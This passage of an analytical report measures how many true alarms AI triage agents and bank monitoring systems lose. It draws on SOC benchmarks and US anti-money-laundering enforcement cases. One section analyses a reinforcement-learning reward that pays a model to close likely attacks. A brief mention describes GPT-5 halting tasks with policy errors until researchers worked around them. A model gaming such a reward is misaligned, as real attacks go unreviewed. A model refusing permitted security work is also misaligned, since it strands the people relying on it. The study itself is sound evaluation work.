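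The two web-server rules also never fired on harmless activity in this sample. A one-line instruction to escalate everything from them would have lost five of the 225 attack alerts and added no false alarms. That instruction is clear only in hindsight, and it might add false alarms on a busy public website, where many rejected requests come from broken links. The agents began each alert with no memory of the last one, but an analyst who had watched this network for a week might well have noticed the pattern, and a system trained on that analyst's decisions could have learned it.

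### Empty searches and second thoughts

The researchers logged every search to see what the agents had found before closing an attack alert. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts (69 of 70) when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% (47 of 155) when at least one did.

An empty result means only that nothing matched that query. For example, a scanner may request each web address once, so a search for other requests to the same address finds nothing, even if the scanner has sent many requests. Across the five designs, agents closed an alert 1,148 times after finding no records, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so finding nothing was practically no evidence that an alert was harmless, though the agents treated it as a reason to close. Because most alerts are harmless, closing was still correct about four times in five, and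 it would be correct more often in a SOC where attacks are rarer.

Empty searches explain only some of the losses. The five designs made 602 wrong closures in total, and in 391 of those the agent had found some records. But empty searches account for all of the extra losses under ReAct compared with Direct-Prompt, since those two designs each closed 47 attack alerts after finding records. ReAct was allowed more searches and more often found nothing.

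Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, and 79 of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, mostly by adding false alarms. In 74 of the 95 changes, the model had looked up nothing new and only reinterpreted the information it already had. Chain-of-Verification changed 157 verdicts, corrected only 25, and increased the number of lost attack alerts from 104 to 158.

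A wrongly escalated alert wastes some of an analyst's time, but nobody reviews a closed one, so closing an alert should require more evidence than escalating one. None of the five designs required that. They ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one (within 25%), and four of them had found fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one.

The designs often missed different attacks. A team that ran all five and read every alert that any of them escalated would have missed only 26 attack alerts (11.6%), but would also have read 143 false alarms. For most of the attacks, the logs contained enough evidence for the model to escalate the alert, but no single design found or recognised that evidence reliably.

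### Alerts closed and attacks lost

ALERT-BENCH counts alerts, but a SOC mostly cares about attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, by Jérémy Canale, counts both. Canale simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 200 employees, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. The simulation also includes legitimate activity that resembles attacks, such as engineers responding to an emergency. One stage combines weak signals into alerts, and a language model then selects which alerts analysts see.

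The losses in the previous section came from two Google models. The small, cheap Gemini 3.1 flash-lite cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to 2.7, but it closed 53% of the alerts that showed an attack and lost 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%). Gemini 4 cut false alarms to 3.3 a day, but it closed 36% of the attack alerts and lost 12 attacks (31%).

There were only about one and a half alerts per attack, far fewer than in the Illinois break-in, so the share of attacks lost was nearly as high as the share of alerts closed. Canale planted 73 attacks in the scored period, but 34 of them never raised an alert.

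Heavy losses also occur with current models such as Gemini 4, although Canale ran it at a low reasoning setting. When Gemini 4 could run its own searches, it lost nine of the 39 attacks, but false alarms rose to 9.3 a day. Without the tables that link devices and accounts to their owners, flash-lite kept 21% of the planted attacks instead of 30%, with no fewer false alarms. Every event the models cited was in the material they had received, so invented evidence does not explain the losses. When attackers tried to mislead the models, the models closed even more attacks.

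These results come from only 39 attacks and a day and a half of simulated activity, so the percentages could easily be ten points too high or too low. The losses also depend on how much authority the model has. Canale built a complete pipeline in which fixed rules limit which alerts the model may close, and it lost far fewer true alarms.

### A reward that pays for closing

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to triage alerts. The model first learned from labelled alerts through supervised training. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program scored its answers and training made the high-scoring ones more likely.

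The scoring looks sensible at first. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point, and closing an attack cost 1. Sending an alert to a person earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. Declaring an alert malicious earned 1 point if that was right and cost half a point if it was wrong. (Smaller terms rewarded the model for citing the right evidence.)

Suppose the chance that an alert is an attack is p. The expected score for closing it is

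$(1-p) \cdot 1 + p \cdot (-1) = 1 - 2p$

and the expected score for sending it to a person is 0.5p. Closing therefore pays whenever

$1 - 2p > 0.5p, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.4$

A model that maximized this reward would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being a real attack. It would refer an alert to a person only if that chance was between 40% and 50%, and above 50% it would declare the alert malicious.

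If the model loses L points for closing a real attack, it scores better by closing an alert than by asking a person when p, the chance of an attack, is below 1/(1.5 + L). For the model to score better by asking whenever that chance exceeds 1%, L would have to be almost 100. That penalty is less extreme than it sounds, because a SOC that closes alerts with a 1% chance of being real is already taking a fair number of risks.

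Canale left ten of the 26 attack types out of training and then tested the model on 83 alerts from those ten types to see how training affected its handling of unfamiliar attacks.

| Training | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed | Familiar attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |
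| Supervised, two passes | 13% | 2% | 89% |

Reinforcement learning made the model close more true alarms as well as more false ones, and it did the most harm on attacks the model hadn't seen. A team that looked only at the last column would have thought the model had improved. A second pass of ordinary supervised training closed the same share of false alarms and did much better on attacks.

The model may give unfamiliar attacks a low p, so that more of them fall below the cut-off, but Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Every trained model reported 90% confidence in every answer, so the p it was using could not be observed, and few of the training examples changed the model much. Reinforcement did reduce wrongful closures in one case, from 27% to 16%, when training covered all 26 attack types. That result is still consistent with the idea that the reward pulls the model towards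 a particular rate of closing, whether it starts above or below that rate.

Raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points should have lowered the cut-off to about 15%, but the results were mixed. Two runs closed 43% and 70% of the unfamiliar attack alerts, compared with 57% and 68% under the original penalty. One reason is that the training method, GRPO, compares several answers for the same alert and rescales their scores to a common spread. If every answer either closes the alert or requests review, the rescaling cancels out the size of the penalty.

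### What Sophos's 1.36% is a share of

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports a much lower loss rate in a working SOC. It describes a system that Sophos used in its managed detection service. Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%.

AACT predicts what an analyst would do with an alert from what analysts have recently done with similar ones, without investigating the alert itself. Its main inputs are the shares of alerts that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, for the same type of alert, the same customer, and the same user or machine. If the predicted chance of an investigation falls below a threshold, AACT closes the alert.

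Sophos looked for AACT's mistakes by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. The sample drew equally from every category of alert so that common types wouldn't crowd out rare ones. An alert counted as a miss if an analyst chose to investigate it. Sophos also kept AACT's closures out of the training data, which prevents the feedback loop described in the previous section.

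Turcotte and colleagues don't give a formula for the 1.36%. It is most likely the share of true alarms that the system closed, since that is what false-negative rate means elsewhere in the paper. It could also mean that 1.36% of the closed alerts were true. In a six-month Sophos dataset of 1.2 million alerts, AACT closed 728,834 and analysts investigated 161,886. AACT would have lost about 2,200 true alarms from that dataset on the first reading, and about 9,900, or nearly 6% of the true alarms, on the second.

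The paper also omits the sample's size and how the researchers weighted it. The weighting matters because a sample that draws equally from every category heavily overrepresents rare alerts.

Even so, this is much better evidence than a supplier's accuracy claim, because people looked at alerts the system would have closed. But the low figure also depends on a cautious threshold. In offline tests with the standard threshold of 0.5, the same kind of model missed about 22% of the alerts that analysts had investigated.

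The losses look even smaller when counted in incidents. In all but two cases, the event behind a missed alert had raised other alerts that AACT handled correctly. By comparison, analysts opened about 30,000 investigations in the six-month dataset. Two is a minimum, since Sophos learned of those cases only afterwards. Both happened because analysts had mislabelled earlier alerts.

Results for older systems look even better. In a 2021 study by Ban and colleagues, a model caught 99.598% of highly critical alerts at one organisation and missed about four in a thousand. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues, which Ban co-wrote, includes this study. The result covers only the most serious class of alert, and the model's inputs aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test. A 2023 follow-up cut false positives by 53% but didn't track the results over time.

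DeepCASE, a system from 2022, groups alerts that occur in similar sequences so that an analyst can label each group at once. According to the same survey, it reduced analysts' workload by 90.53% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. If "cases" means all alerts, the underestimated ones could still include up to a tenth of the true alerts at a site like the Illinois centre, where one alert in 10,000 is a true attack.

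Turcotte and colleagues ran DeepCASE on the Austrian institute's recordings, and it lost 33% of the attack alerts. That figure includes attack alerts that DeepCASE left unscored, which an analyst would review in normal use. Of the attack alerts it did score, it lost 6.8%. AACT, which has to score every alert, lost 9.0% on the same data, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour either system.

### Newer models and commercial agents

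Newer models have done well in tests that give them the evidence behind each alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 135 network alerts, each with a recording of the traffic around it; 55 of the alerts were true. The traffic came from two public datasets that mark which connections were malicious. GPT-5 missed three of the 55 true alarms and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one.

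These models are newer than the one in ALERT-BENCH, but they also had an easier task because they didn't have to work out where to look, so the two tests can't show how much of the improvement came from the models. The sample is also small, so a model that really loses 5% of true alarms would still miss at most one of 55 about a quarter of the time. On longer investigations, which asked for a full account of an attack, the better of the two models answered every question correctly in only eight of 25 cases. GPT-5 also stopped partway through some tasks with policy-violation errors until the researchers found a workaround. A SOC that uses such a model would need somewhere to send the alerts the model refuses.

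Amazon Web Services (AWS) built a larger test, *SIR-Bench*, for its own investigation agent (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026). It has 794 cases, made by taking 129 patterns from AWS's records of past security incidents and replaying variations of them in real cloud accounts. The agent missed 14 of the 475 true incidents (2.9%) and rejected 73.4% of the 319 false alarms. AWS estimates that experienced analysts working under time pressure detect 85–90% of true incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms, though those analysts didn't work on the same cases.

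The agent missed 0.7% of password-guessing attacks and 6% of incidents caused by misconfigured systems. The published results by incident type imply that it rejected about 69% of false alarms overall, slightly below the headline figure.

Several features of the test probably helped the agent. AWS built both the agent and the test. Security engineers discarded about 15% of the proposed variations, some of them because they left too little evidence. Excluding those is reasonable for a test of investigation, but real attacks that leave little evidence are the ones an agent is most likely to close. The 794 cases also come from only 129 patterns, so the 14 misses may reflect just a few weaknesses.

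Independent evidence on commercial agents is limited. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested an agent from Dropzone AI as an assistant to human analysts, who worked 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately with it in simulated scenarios. These results support using the agent as an assistant, but overall accuracy doesn't measure the share of true alarms lost, and an agent that closes alerts alone has no analyst to correct its mistakes.

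In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested a team of cooperating agents on alerts from real companies. They don't report a loss rate, but the system's F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.78. F1 combines precision with the share of true alarms caught, so this score is compatible with any loss rate from zero to 36%. Their main result is a fall in the "false-positive rate" from 24.9% to 14.2%. However, they define this rate using "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which, read literally, would be alerts that the system wrongly dismissed.

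Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, asked language models to search raw Windows logs for signs of attack, with no alert to start from. The company behind the test, Simbian, sells security software. None of the 11 models found more than half of the evidence for every type of attack tactic, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. These misses are detection failures, so they don't belong in a loss rate for triage, but triage agents also have to search logs, and the ALERT-BENCH agents often went wrong there.

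### Why the figures differ so much

Very different systems have been tested on related data from the Austrian recordings. *CT0* (2026) reports the worst result, from a language model trained for security work. The model ranked groups of alerts using little more than the rule name and a rough count, and reviewers would then read the top quarter. That quarter contained 6% of the groups linked to an attack, compared with about 25% expected from a random quarter and 42.4% from ranking the groups by number of alerts. AACT, which could learn from earlier labelled alerts, lost 9% of true alarms on the recordings. The ALERT-BENCH agents, which could search the logs but had no history, lost 40–70%. The information available to a system may therefore matter more than which model it uses.

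| Source | Setting and system | True alarms lost | How the testers knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues | Recorded attack; GPT-4.1 in five designs | 40.4–70.2% of 225 alerts | Marked attack events |
| Canale | Simulated company; Gemini 4 and Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 31% and 44% of 39 detected attacks | Planted attacks |
| *CT0* | Recorded attacks; model that ranks alert groups | 94% of attack-linked groups | Marked attack events |
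| Turcotte and colleagues | Recorded attacks; AACT | 9.0% of attack alerts | Marked attack events |
| Turcotte and colleagues | Recorded attacks; DeepCASE | 33% of attack alerts, or 6.8% of those it scored | Marked attack events |
| Turcotte and colleagues | Sophos's SOC; AACT | 1.36%, probably of alerts worth investigating | Analysts' review of a sample |
| Begimher and colleagues | Replayed cloud incidents; AWS's agent | 2.9% of 475 incidents | Staged attacks, checked by engineers |
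| Jajodia and colleagues | Recorded traffic; GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5% and 1.8% of 55 alerts | Marked malicious traffic |
| Ban and colleagues | One organisation's alerts; screening model | 0.4% of highly critical alerts | "Highly critical" label |

Some of the difference in true alarms lost comes from how strictly each system filters alerts. In the Sophos dataset, AACT closed about 70% of the harmless alerts, and AWS's agent closed 73%. The Gemini models closed about 90%, and the ALERT-BENCH designs closed between 93% and 99.9%. The discriminability index d′ from the first section roughly separates strictness from skill. If the scores followed bell curves, d′ would be about 2.5 for AWS's agent, 2.7 for AACT and 3.3 for Direct-Prompt, the ALERT-BENCH design that lost 40% of true alarms.

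By this measure, Direct-Prompt separated true alerts from harmless ones at least as well as AACT did, but it closed far too many alerts. The comparison makes Direct-Prompt look better than it should, because many of the harmless alerts in ALERT-BENCH were routine events such as successful email logins, and the estimate is based on a single false alarm. For the two Gemini models, d′ is only 1.3 and 1.6. Canale's harmless alerts looked much more like attacks, and the overlap was so large that no threshold would have given both a short queue and a low loss rate.

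The same system can lose a different share of true alarms when the mix of attacks changes. AWS's agent would lose under 1% of true alarms in a SOC that saw only password guessing and 6% in one that saw only misconfigurations. ALERT-BENCH consists almost entirely of web scanning, so its loss rates are weak evidence of how many true alarms about stolen passwords or malicious insiders a system would lose.

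Whether closing an alert is a mistake can depend on how a true alarm is defined. In ALERT-BENCH, closing one rejected web request from an attacker's scanner counts as a loss. At Sophos, an alert is true if an analyst thinks it deserves an investigation. An analyst might decide that the same scan didn't, and AACT would then be right to close it. Analysts investigated about 13% of the alerts in Sophos's dataset, while successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of those in Illinois, so the 1.36% mostly describes alerts far less serious than a break-in.

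AACT probably also does better on familiar alerts, because most of its evidence comes from past decisions about similar ones. If a customer has never had a type of alert, AACT sets that customer's investigation rate for it to zero, the same as if analysts had always dismissed it. Other inputs can compensate, including the rate across all customers and the time since the type last appeared, but nobody has published AACT's loss rate for new types of attack. Canale's small model lost three times as many unfamiliar attack alerts as familiar ones even before reinforcement training.

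Alert screening that adapts over time can also start to miss attacks it used to catch. *STRAL* (2026) reports that on one dataset the adapted system caught more attacks in total than the original but missed a substantial number that the original had caught. An overall loss rate would have shown only the improvement.

Finally, AACT copies its analysts' mistakes, which Sophos's method can't count. Suppose 100 alerts come from real attacks and analysts would recognise 90 of them, the top of the range AWS gives for experienced analysts. If AACT loses 1.36% of those 90, it loses about one. Because it has learned from analysts who take the other 10 for harmless, it might close about 70% of those, as it does with harmless alerts in general. It would then close about eight of the 100 real attack alerts, of which Sophos's method would count one.

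The other seven are real losses, but the analysts would have dismissed them anyway. The 1.36% figure is therefore about right for deciding whether to use AACT in place of those analysts, but much too low for estimating how many attacks get through.

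## True alarms lost in fraud and money-laundering monitoring

Sophos tested its triage system by asking analysts to review a sample of the alerts it would have closed. At least one large bank was running a similar check as early as 2007. In this check, which banks call below-threshold testing, investigators review cases that scored slightly too low to raise an alert, and the bank counts how many it should have reported.

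The best-documented results come from enforcement cases where US regulators penalised banks for ignoring such tests or never running them. These banks had unusually poor programmes, so their figures don't describe a typical bank. But the alerts concerned real customers, and in several cases somebody later examined the ones the bank had suppressed.

### From transactions to reports

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) against U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth-largest bank, describes two monitoring tools that the bank ran on its transaction data. One, called Security Blanket, scored each event every month for how unusual it was, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals. The other was a set of 22 rules, called Queries, that checked for recognised signs of laundering. An investigator reviewed each alert and decided whether the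 bank should file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Some banks combine related alerts into a case before an investigator reviews them.

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that they involve money from crime, are designed to evade reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. It normally has 30 days to file after detecting the activity. A true alarm here is therefore an alert that led to a SAR or should have led to one. This standard is much lower than proof of laundering, which a bank can seldom establish, so some properly reported customers will turn out to be innocent.

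Payment-fraud screening has to work much faster. Software scores a card payment or transfer within seconds, then releases it, blocks it or holds it for a check. The bank usually learns of missed fraud when a customer files a claim.

Suppose a detector flags 500 fraudulent payments in a month, and the pruning stage releases 100 of them. Customers' claims will reveal most of the 100, so the bank can work out, without re-examining any closed alerts, that pruning lost close to 20% of the true alarms. Laundering doesn't lead to customer claims, so to measure the same rate for laundering, the bank has to pay investigators to re-examine closed alerts.

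### The caps at U.S. Bank

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the fullest public account of a bank that looked for the true alarms it was missing and then stopped looking. On the advice of the software's supplier, U.S. Bank set its monitoring tool, Security Blanket, to raise a fixed number of alerts each month, whatever the level of risk. According to the Department of Justice, the bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. It also capped alerts from the six Queries that raised the most. The software ranked the accounts, but managers chose how far down the list anyone would read, so this was not AI triage.

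Managers set the number of alerts to investigate according to how many staff they had. For much of the period the bank had between 25 and 30 investigators, and it had about 30 in 2012, when it held more than $340 billion in assets. One employee wrote that the number of Query alerts staff worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin".

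A separate rule stopped a Query from raising a new alert on any account that had raised one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. In 2013 a review of three Queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. (The Department of Justice puts the figure at "as many as 6,000".)

Some rule of this kind is sensible, because an investigator who has just examined an account doesn't need a new alert for every deposit. Many of the 6,888 alerts may have concerned the same customers, so the number of customers missed could be much smaller. But the rule applied even if the first alert had not led to a SAR. If an investigator had wrongly dismissed that alert, the bank would get no further alerts to help it notice the mistake for the next three months.

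The bank didn't always review the alerts that escaped these limits either. In June 2013, a review of wire transfers found that more than 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, had triggered alerts, and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

### What the 50% describes

Starting in 2007, the bank sampled alerts just below the Query limits and had investigators review them. In November 2011, its staff reported that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a SAR. The Department of Justice describes the same results as averages of 30% to 80%, perhaps because the rate varied from one Query to another.

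At a rate of 50%, investigators reviewed an average of two cases for each report they produced. A bank with a legal duty to report suspicious activity can hardly justify stopping its review at that point. But the testers sampled just below the cutoff, where the suppressed alerts had the highest scores, so the figure doesn't show that half of all suppressed alerts were suspicious. Other figures from the same bank are lower.

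| What was examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases just below the Query limits, 2010–11 | 50% led to a SAR |
| 68 accounts below the Query limits in 2013 | 38% "productive or potentially productive" |
| 97 accounts below the Security Blanket limit | 22% "productive or potentially productive" |
| 24,179 alerts raised when the bank re-ran its monitoring | About 9% as many SARs as alerts |
| Security Blanket alerts lost by cutting the limit from 1,000 a month to 500, April 2006 to December 2008 | Estimated 561 SARs from at most 16,500 alerts, or at least 3.4% |

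These rows don't form a smooth curve because they cover different tools and years. An outside consultant produced the second and third rows and counted an account as productive if it could find no reasonable explanation for the activity, which is a looser test than filing a SAR. The 24,179 alerts also include some on high-risk customers and money transfers that were unrelated to the caps. Even so, applying the 50% to every suppressed alert could easily overstate the number of missed reports several times over.

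The bank re-ran its monitoring under a 2015 settlement with its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late SARs, covering more than $318 million of suspicious activity, to suppressed alerts. Of those, 987 came from six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014. The other 541 came from a separate review of Queries between September 2015 and February 2016, when the bank had already lifted most of its caps. Some of the 987 also came from Queries whose coverage the bank had widened, so the caps alone probably account for somewhat fewer.

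However, each review covered only six months, and the bank had kept its caps for at least five years. If every half-year had produced 987 late reports, the total over five years would be nearly 10,000. FinCEN says only that a longer review would have found many more. Calculating a loss rate would also require the number of SARs the bank filed on time in those months, which isn't in FinCEN's assessment.

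### A cap or a backlog

If the number of investigators was fixed, the caps did little harm by themselves. Thirty people could read a limited number of alerts, and they would have started with the highest scores anyway. Lifting the caps without hiring anyone would have moved the suppressed alerts into a backlog that nobody reached. But the regulators objected to the bank treating its staffing as fixed. FinCEN had already told banks that it considered alert caps based on staffing reckless.

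TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018 and handled fewer than 60% of alerts within its own time limits, according to FinCEN's order against the bank. Thousands waited almost a year for an investigation. When a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, the head of anti-money-laundering responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

Backlogs and alert caps both delay suspicious activity reports, but a backlog is much harder to hide. TD Bank's directors received regular updates that marked the queue red. At U.S. Bank, the suppressed alerts were not in any queue, so the staff appeared to be keeping up.

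TD Bank's larger failure was excluding most of its transaction volume from monitoring. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it monitored only about 8%, because it left out all domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts, most cheques and several other types of payment. About $18.3 trillion of activity went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Testing below the alert threshold could not have found suspicious transactions in that activity, because they never received a score.

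### The end of the testing

Some U.S. Bank employees wanted to lower the thresholds after they saw the test results. Instead, the bank stopped testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it stopped because the tests kept showing a problem it was failing to address. In 2009, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer had written that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should investigate more alerts because of the results.

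The bank also kept the caps from the OCC. In 2013 employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that warned of missed SARs and possible fines, but a senior official removed the references to alert caps. The caps became known only in 2014. Bethencourt, in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*, reports that the anti-money-laundering officer at the time bypassed his superior and emailed the chief risk officer, who the following month hired a lawyer to investigate, after the OCC had also raised questions.

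FinCEN's 2018 penalty was $185 million, and Bethencourt puts the total from all agencies at more than $613 million. The bank's parent company admitted wilfully failing to maintain an effective programme and to report suspicious transactions.

In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and the OCC had warned the bank several times. FinCEN acknowledged that he had obtained funding to replace the monitoring system, and his spokesman said that regulators had recognised some of his improvements. FinCEN didn't say who had decided to end the testing.

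A fine on an individual changes the incentives described earlier, because a manager can't pass it on to shareholders. The fine is small compared with the bank's penalties, but it may matter more to whoever sets the next alert threshold.

### Wachovia's 300 alerts a month

U.S. Bank had a clear precedent in Wachovia, a large bank that Wells Fargo took over at the end of 2008. Wachovia handled more than six million wire transfers a month for foreign banks. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) describes how Wachovia repeatedly adjusted its system to keep alerts on these banks at around 300 a month, the most its staff could review. A second system, which monitored the wire transfers themselves, sometimes raised as few as 80 alerts a month.

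The number of alerts understates the work. An alert covered 1,400 transactions on average and as many as 30,000, so an investigator could spend days on one and still overlook the few transactions that mattered. When Wachovia removed the caps in April 2009, the number of wire alerts began to vary from month to month and sometimes passed 500. That number is still very small for six million transfers, so the cap was probably not the only reason that suspicious wires went unnoticed. FinCEN found that the system monitored each foreign bank as a whole and wasn't designed to pick out suspicious individual transactions.

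FinCEN also reports that in 2008 one unit at Wachovia cleared a backlog of about 5,000 alerts on cash transactions without referring any for further review. Later reviewers sampled 100 of these alerts and judged that 85 showed signs of suspicious activity and should have been referred.

It isn't clear whether the sample came from all 5,000 alerts or only from the 30% with obvious warning signs, such as round amounts or cash deposits on consecutive days. If it was drawn at random from all 5,000, the unit wrongly closed about 4,250 alerts. If it came only from the 30%, the unit wrongly closed about 1,275 of those, and the number among the rest is unknown. People, not software, closed these alerts. Anyone comparing an AI model with human reviewers should allow for the possibility that the reviewers were under orders to clear a backlog.

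Wachovia neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to Bethencourt, it paid $160 million in penalties, and neither LaFontaine nor his staff at U.S. Bank thought the case was significant enough to change anything.

### Rabobank's list of trusted customers

Rabobank's Californian subsidiary cut its alerts by keeping a "Verified List" of customers. It told staff not to review these customers' transactions, even when the transactions raised an alert or the customer's behaviour had changed dramatically. The list grew from fewer than 10 customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 by 2012 because managers told staff to add to it aggressively, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rabobank NA Pleads Guilty, Agrees to Pay Over $360 Million*.

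The list probably grew because each new name permanently reduced the investigators' workload. The law firm Paul, Weiss, citing the agreed statement of facts, notes that the bank at times had three employees to investigate more than 2,300 alerts a month, or roughly 35 per person every working day.

This works the same way as the exclusions that accumulate in security rules, but the selection of cases is worse. Some of Rabobank's alerts were on customers the bank had already reported as suspicious, and branches near the Mexican border depended heavily on those customers' cash. A model trained on the bank's closed alerts would have learned to treat such customers as safe.

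In 2018 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct the OCC's examination and agreed to forfeit about $369 million. The Department of Justice doesn't say how many true alerts the list suppressed.

### Merrill Lynch and a threshold of 20

U.S. Bank's alert threshold was too high for its legal duties, but at Merrill Lynch, a stockbroker owned by Bank of America, the scores themselves seem to have been part of the problem. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) describes a system that grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Investigators saw only the groups that scored 20 or more. A group's score could rise if the system detected more related events, but events still below the threshold after 13 months dropped out without investigation.

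The two firms regularly sampled groups below 20 to estimate how many would lead to a SAR. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that certain groups below 20 had high SAR rates, in some instances higher than those of groups above 20.

If a score works well, cases above the line should nearly always be more likely to lead to a SAR than cases below it. Where the reverse is true, a bank can find more suspicious activity without hiring anyone. Suppose investigators read 100 groups of one type above the line and file SARs on 10, while 100 unread groups of another type below it would produce 20. By reading the second type instead, they would file twice as many SARs for the same amount of work.

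Bank of America and Merrill didn't lower the threshold until December 2023, more than three and a half years after the earliest results the SEC cites. They then reviewed old groups that had scored below the threshold, and Merrill filed "numerous" late SARs. The SEC doesn't give a count but says the unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars. Merrill agreed to pay $7.5 million without admitting the findings. Bank of America told Private Banker International that it continually reviews and improves its systems.

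Merrill's tests, like U.S. Bank's, became evidence against the company that ran them. But Wachovia's case suggests that skipping such tests is not safer, since FinCEN criticised it for having almost no record of checking whether its number of alerts was appropriate. Still, a bank that never samples below its threshold has no document proving what it knew, and I suspect some managers find this reassuring.

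### An automated system that closed too much

Only one of these cases concerns software that, like AI triage, closed alerts another system had raised. In May 2026 the OCC (2026) announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank, a small New York bank that had rapidly expanded its payment processing business. Its clients include the money-transfer company Wise and the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*.

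The OCC's *Consent Order* describes an "automated alert triage system" with flaws in its logic, data and methodology. Because of these flaws, the system closed alerts that should have gone to a person, and it closed a very high percentage of the alerts it received. The bank neither admitted nor denied this.

The order doesn't specify whether the system used machine learning or fixed rules, so this can't be called the first penalty for AI triage. It also gives no figures. Most money-laundering alerts deserve closing, so a high closure rate alone isn't evidence of error. The OCC based its finding on flaws it identified in the design. The bank's internal auditor had missed weaknesses in the programme and hadn't effectively tested its high-risk areas.

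The bank must now hire an outside consultant to decide whether it should have filed more SARs. American Banker notes that the review can cover transactions the system closed automatically. If it does, the consultant can count the true alarms an automated triage system lost at a working bank. But the report goes to the bank's board and the OCC, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

### The case for machine learning

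Fixed caps, trusted-customer lists and badly calibrated scores are all crude ways to choose which alerts to read. A model that ranked cases more accurately could help the same investigators find more true alarms. Merrill's results suggest there was plenty of room for improvement.

The best-known claim of this kind comes from HSBC, which developed a monitoring system with Google Cloud. The two companies have said that it finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as HSBC's earlier approach, with about 60% fewer false positives. If those figures are right, the system is better at distinguishing suspicious activity from legitimate activity, since raising the alert threshold alone would reduce false positives without finding more suspicious activity.

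Even so, the headline figures don't include a loss rate. Suppose the old rules found 100 suspicious customers and the new model finds 200. Those 200 might include all of the original 100, or only 60 of them and 140 new ones. In the second case, the model is still much better overall, but it misses 40 customers the old rules caught, and those 40 may share a method that the model detects poorly. To measure the loss, the bank would have to run both systems for a time and investigate the alerts that only the old one raised.

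HSBC's result also reflects more than pruning, because a model that examines customers directly can flag people the old rules missed. A triage model that only reviews alerts from those rules can't do this, so its supplier shouldn't use HSBC's figures as evidence for it.

Academic work has addressed the training data more directly. In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, Jullum and colleagues (2020) trained a model on three kinds of transaction from DNB, Norway's largest bank: those the bank had reported to the authorities, those it had investigated but not reported, and ordinary ones that nobody had investigated. They found that leaving out the investigated but unreported transactions, a common practice at the time, could make the model worse, as could leaving out the ordinary ones. Their method outperformed the bank's existing approach.

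Both findings make sense. A model trained only on reported cases and ordinary payments may learn what triggers an alert, which the bank's rules already capture, rather than what separates a reportable alert from a harmless one. Training only on past alerts leaves out the far larger number of payments that the rules did not flag.

The labels, however, came from the bank's own past decisions, and ordinary transactions counted as innocent because nobody had checked them. That assumption does little harm in a random sample of ordinary transactions, since nearly all of them would have been innocent. U.S. Bank's reviews covered about 1.7 billion deposit-account transactions and led to only about two thousand reports.

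Near the alert threshold, the same assumption can be badly wrong. If U.S. Bank had trained a model in 2011 and labelled everything below its caps as innocent, about half of the labels just under the Query limits would have been false. The model would have learned to reproduce the caps. A bank can avoid this by adding the results of its below-threshold tests to the training data, since somebody has investigated those cases.

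### What US regulators expect

American regulators have not set a maximum loss rate for money-laundering alerts. Their expectations come mostly from the enforcement cases. Banks should set thresholds according to risk rather than staffing, have someone independent check the system, and act on any suspicious activity they find below the threshold. Regulators don't object to automation as such. When FinCEN fined LaFontaine, its director said the agency encourages new technology against money laundering, as long as banks use it properly.

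The OCC had been recommending an independent check of U.S. Bank's monitoring system since 2008. Instead, the manager who ran the system wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that he was "not making any representation" that he was validating anything. The manager also told him that a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

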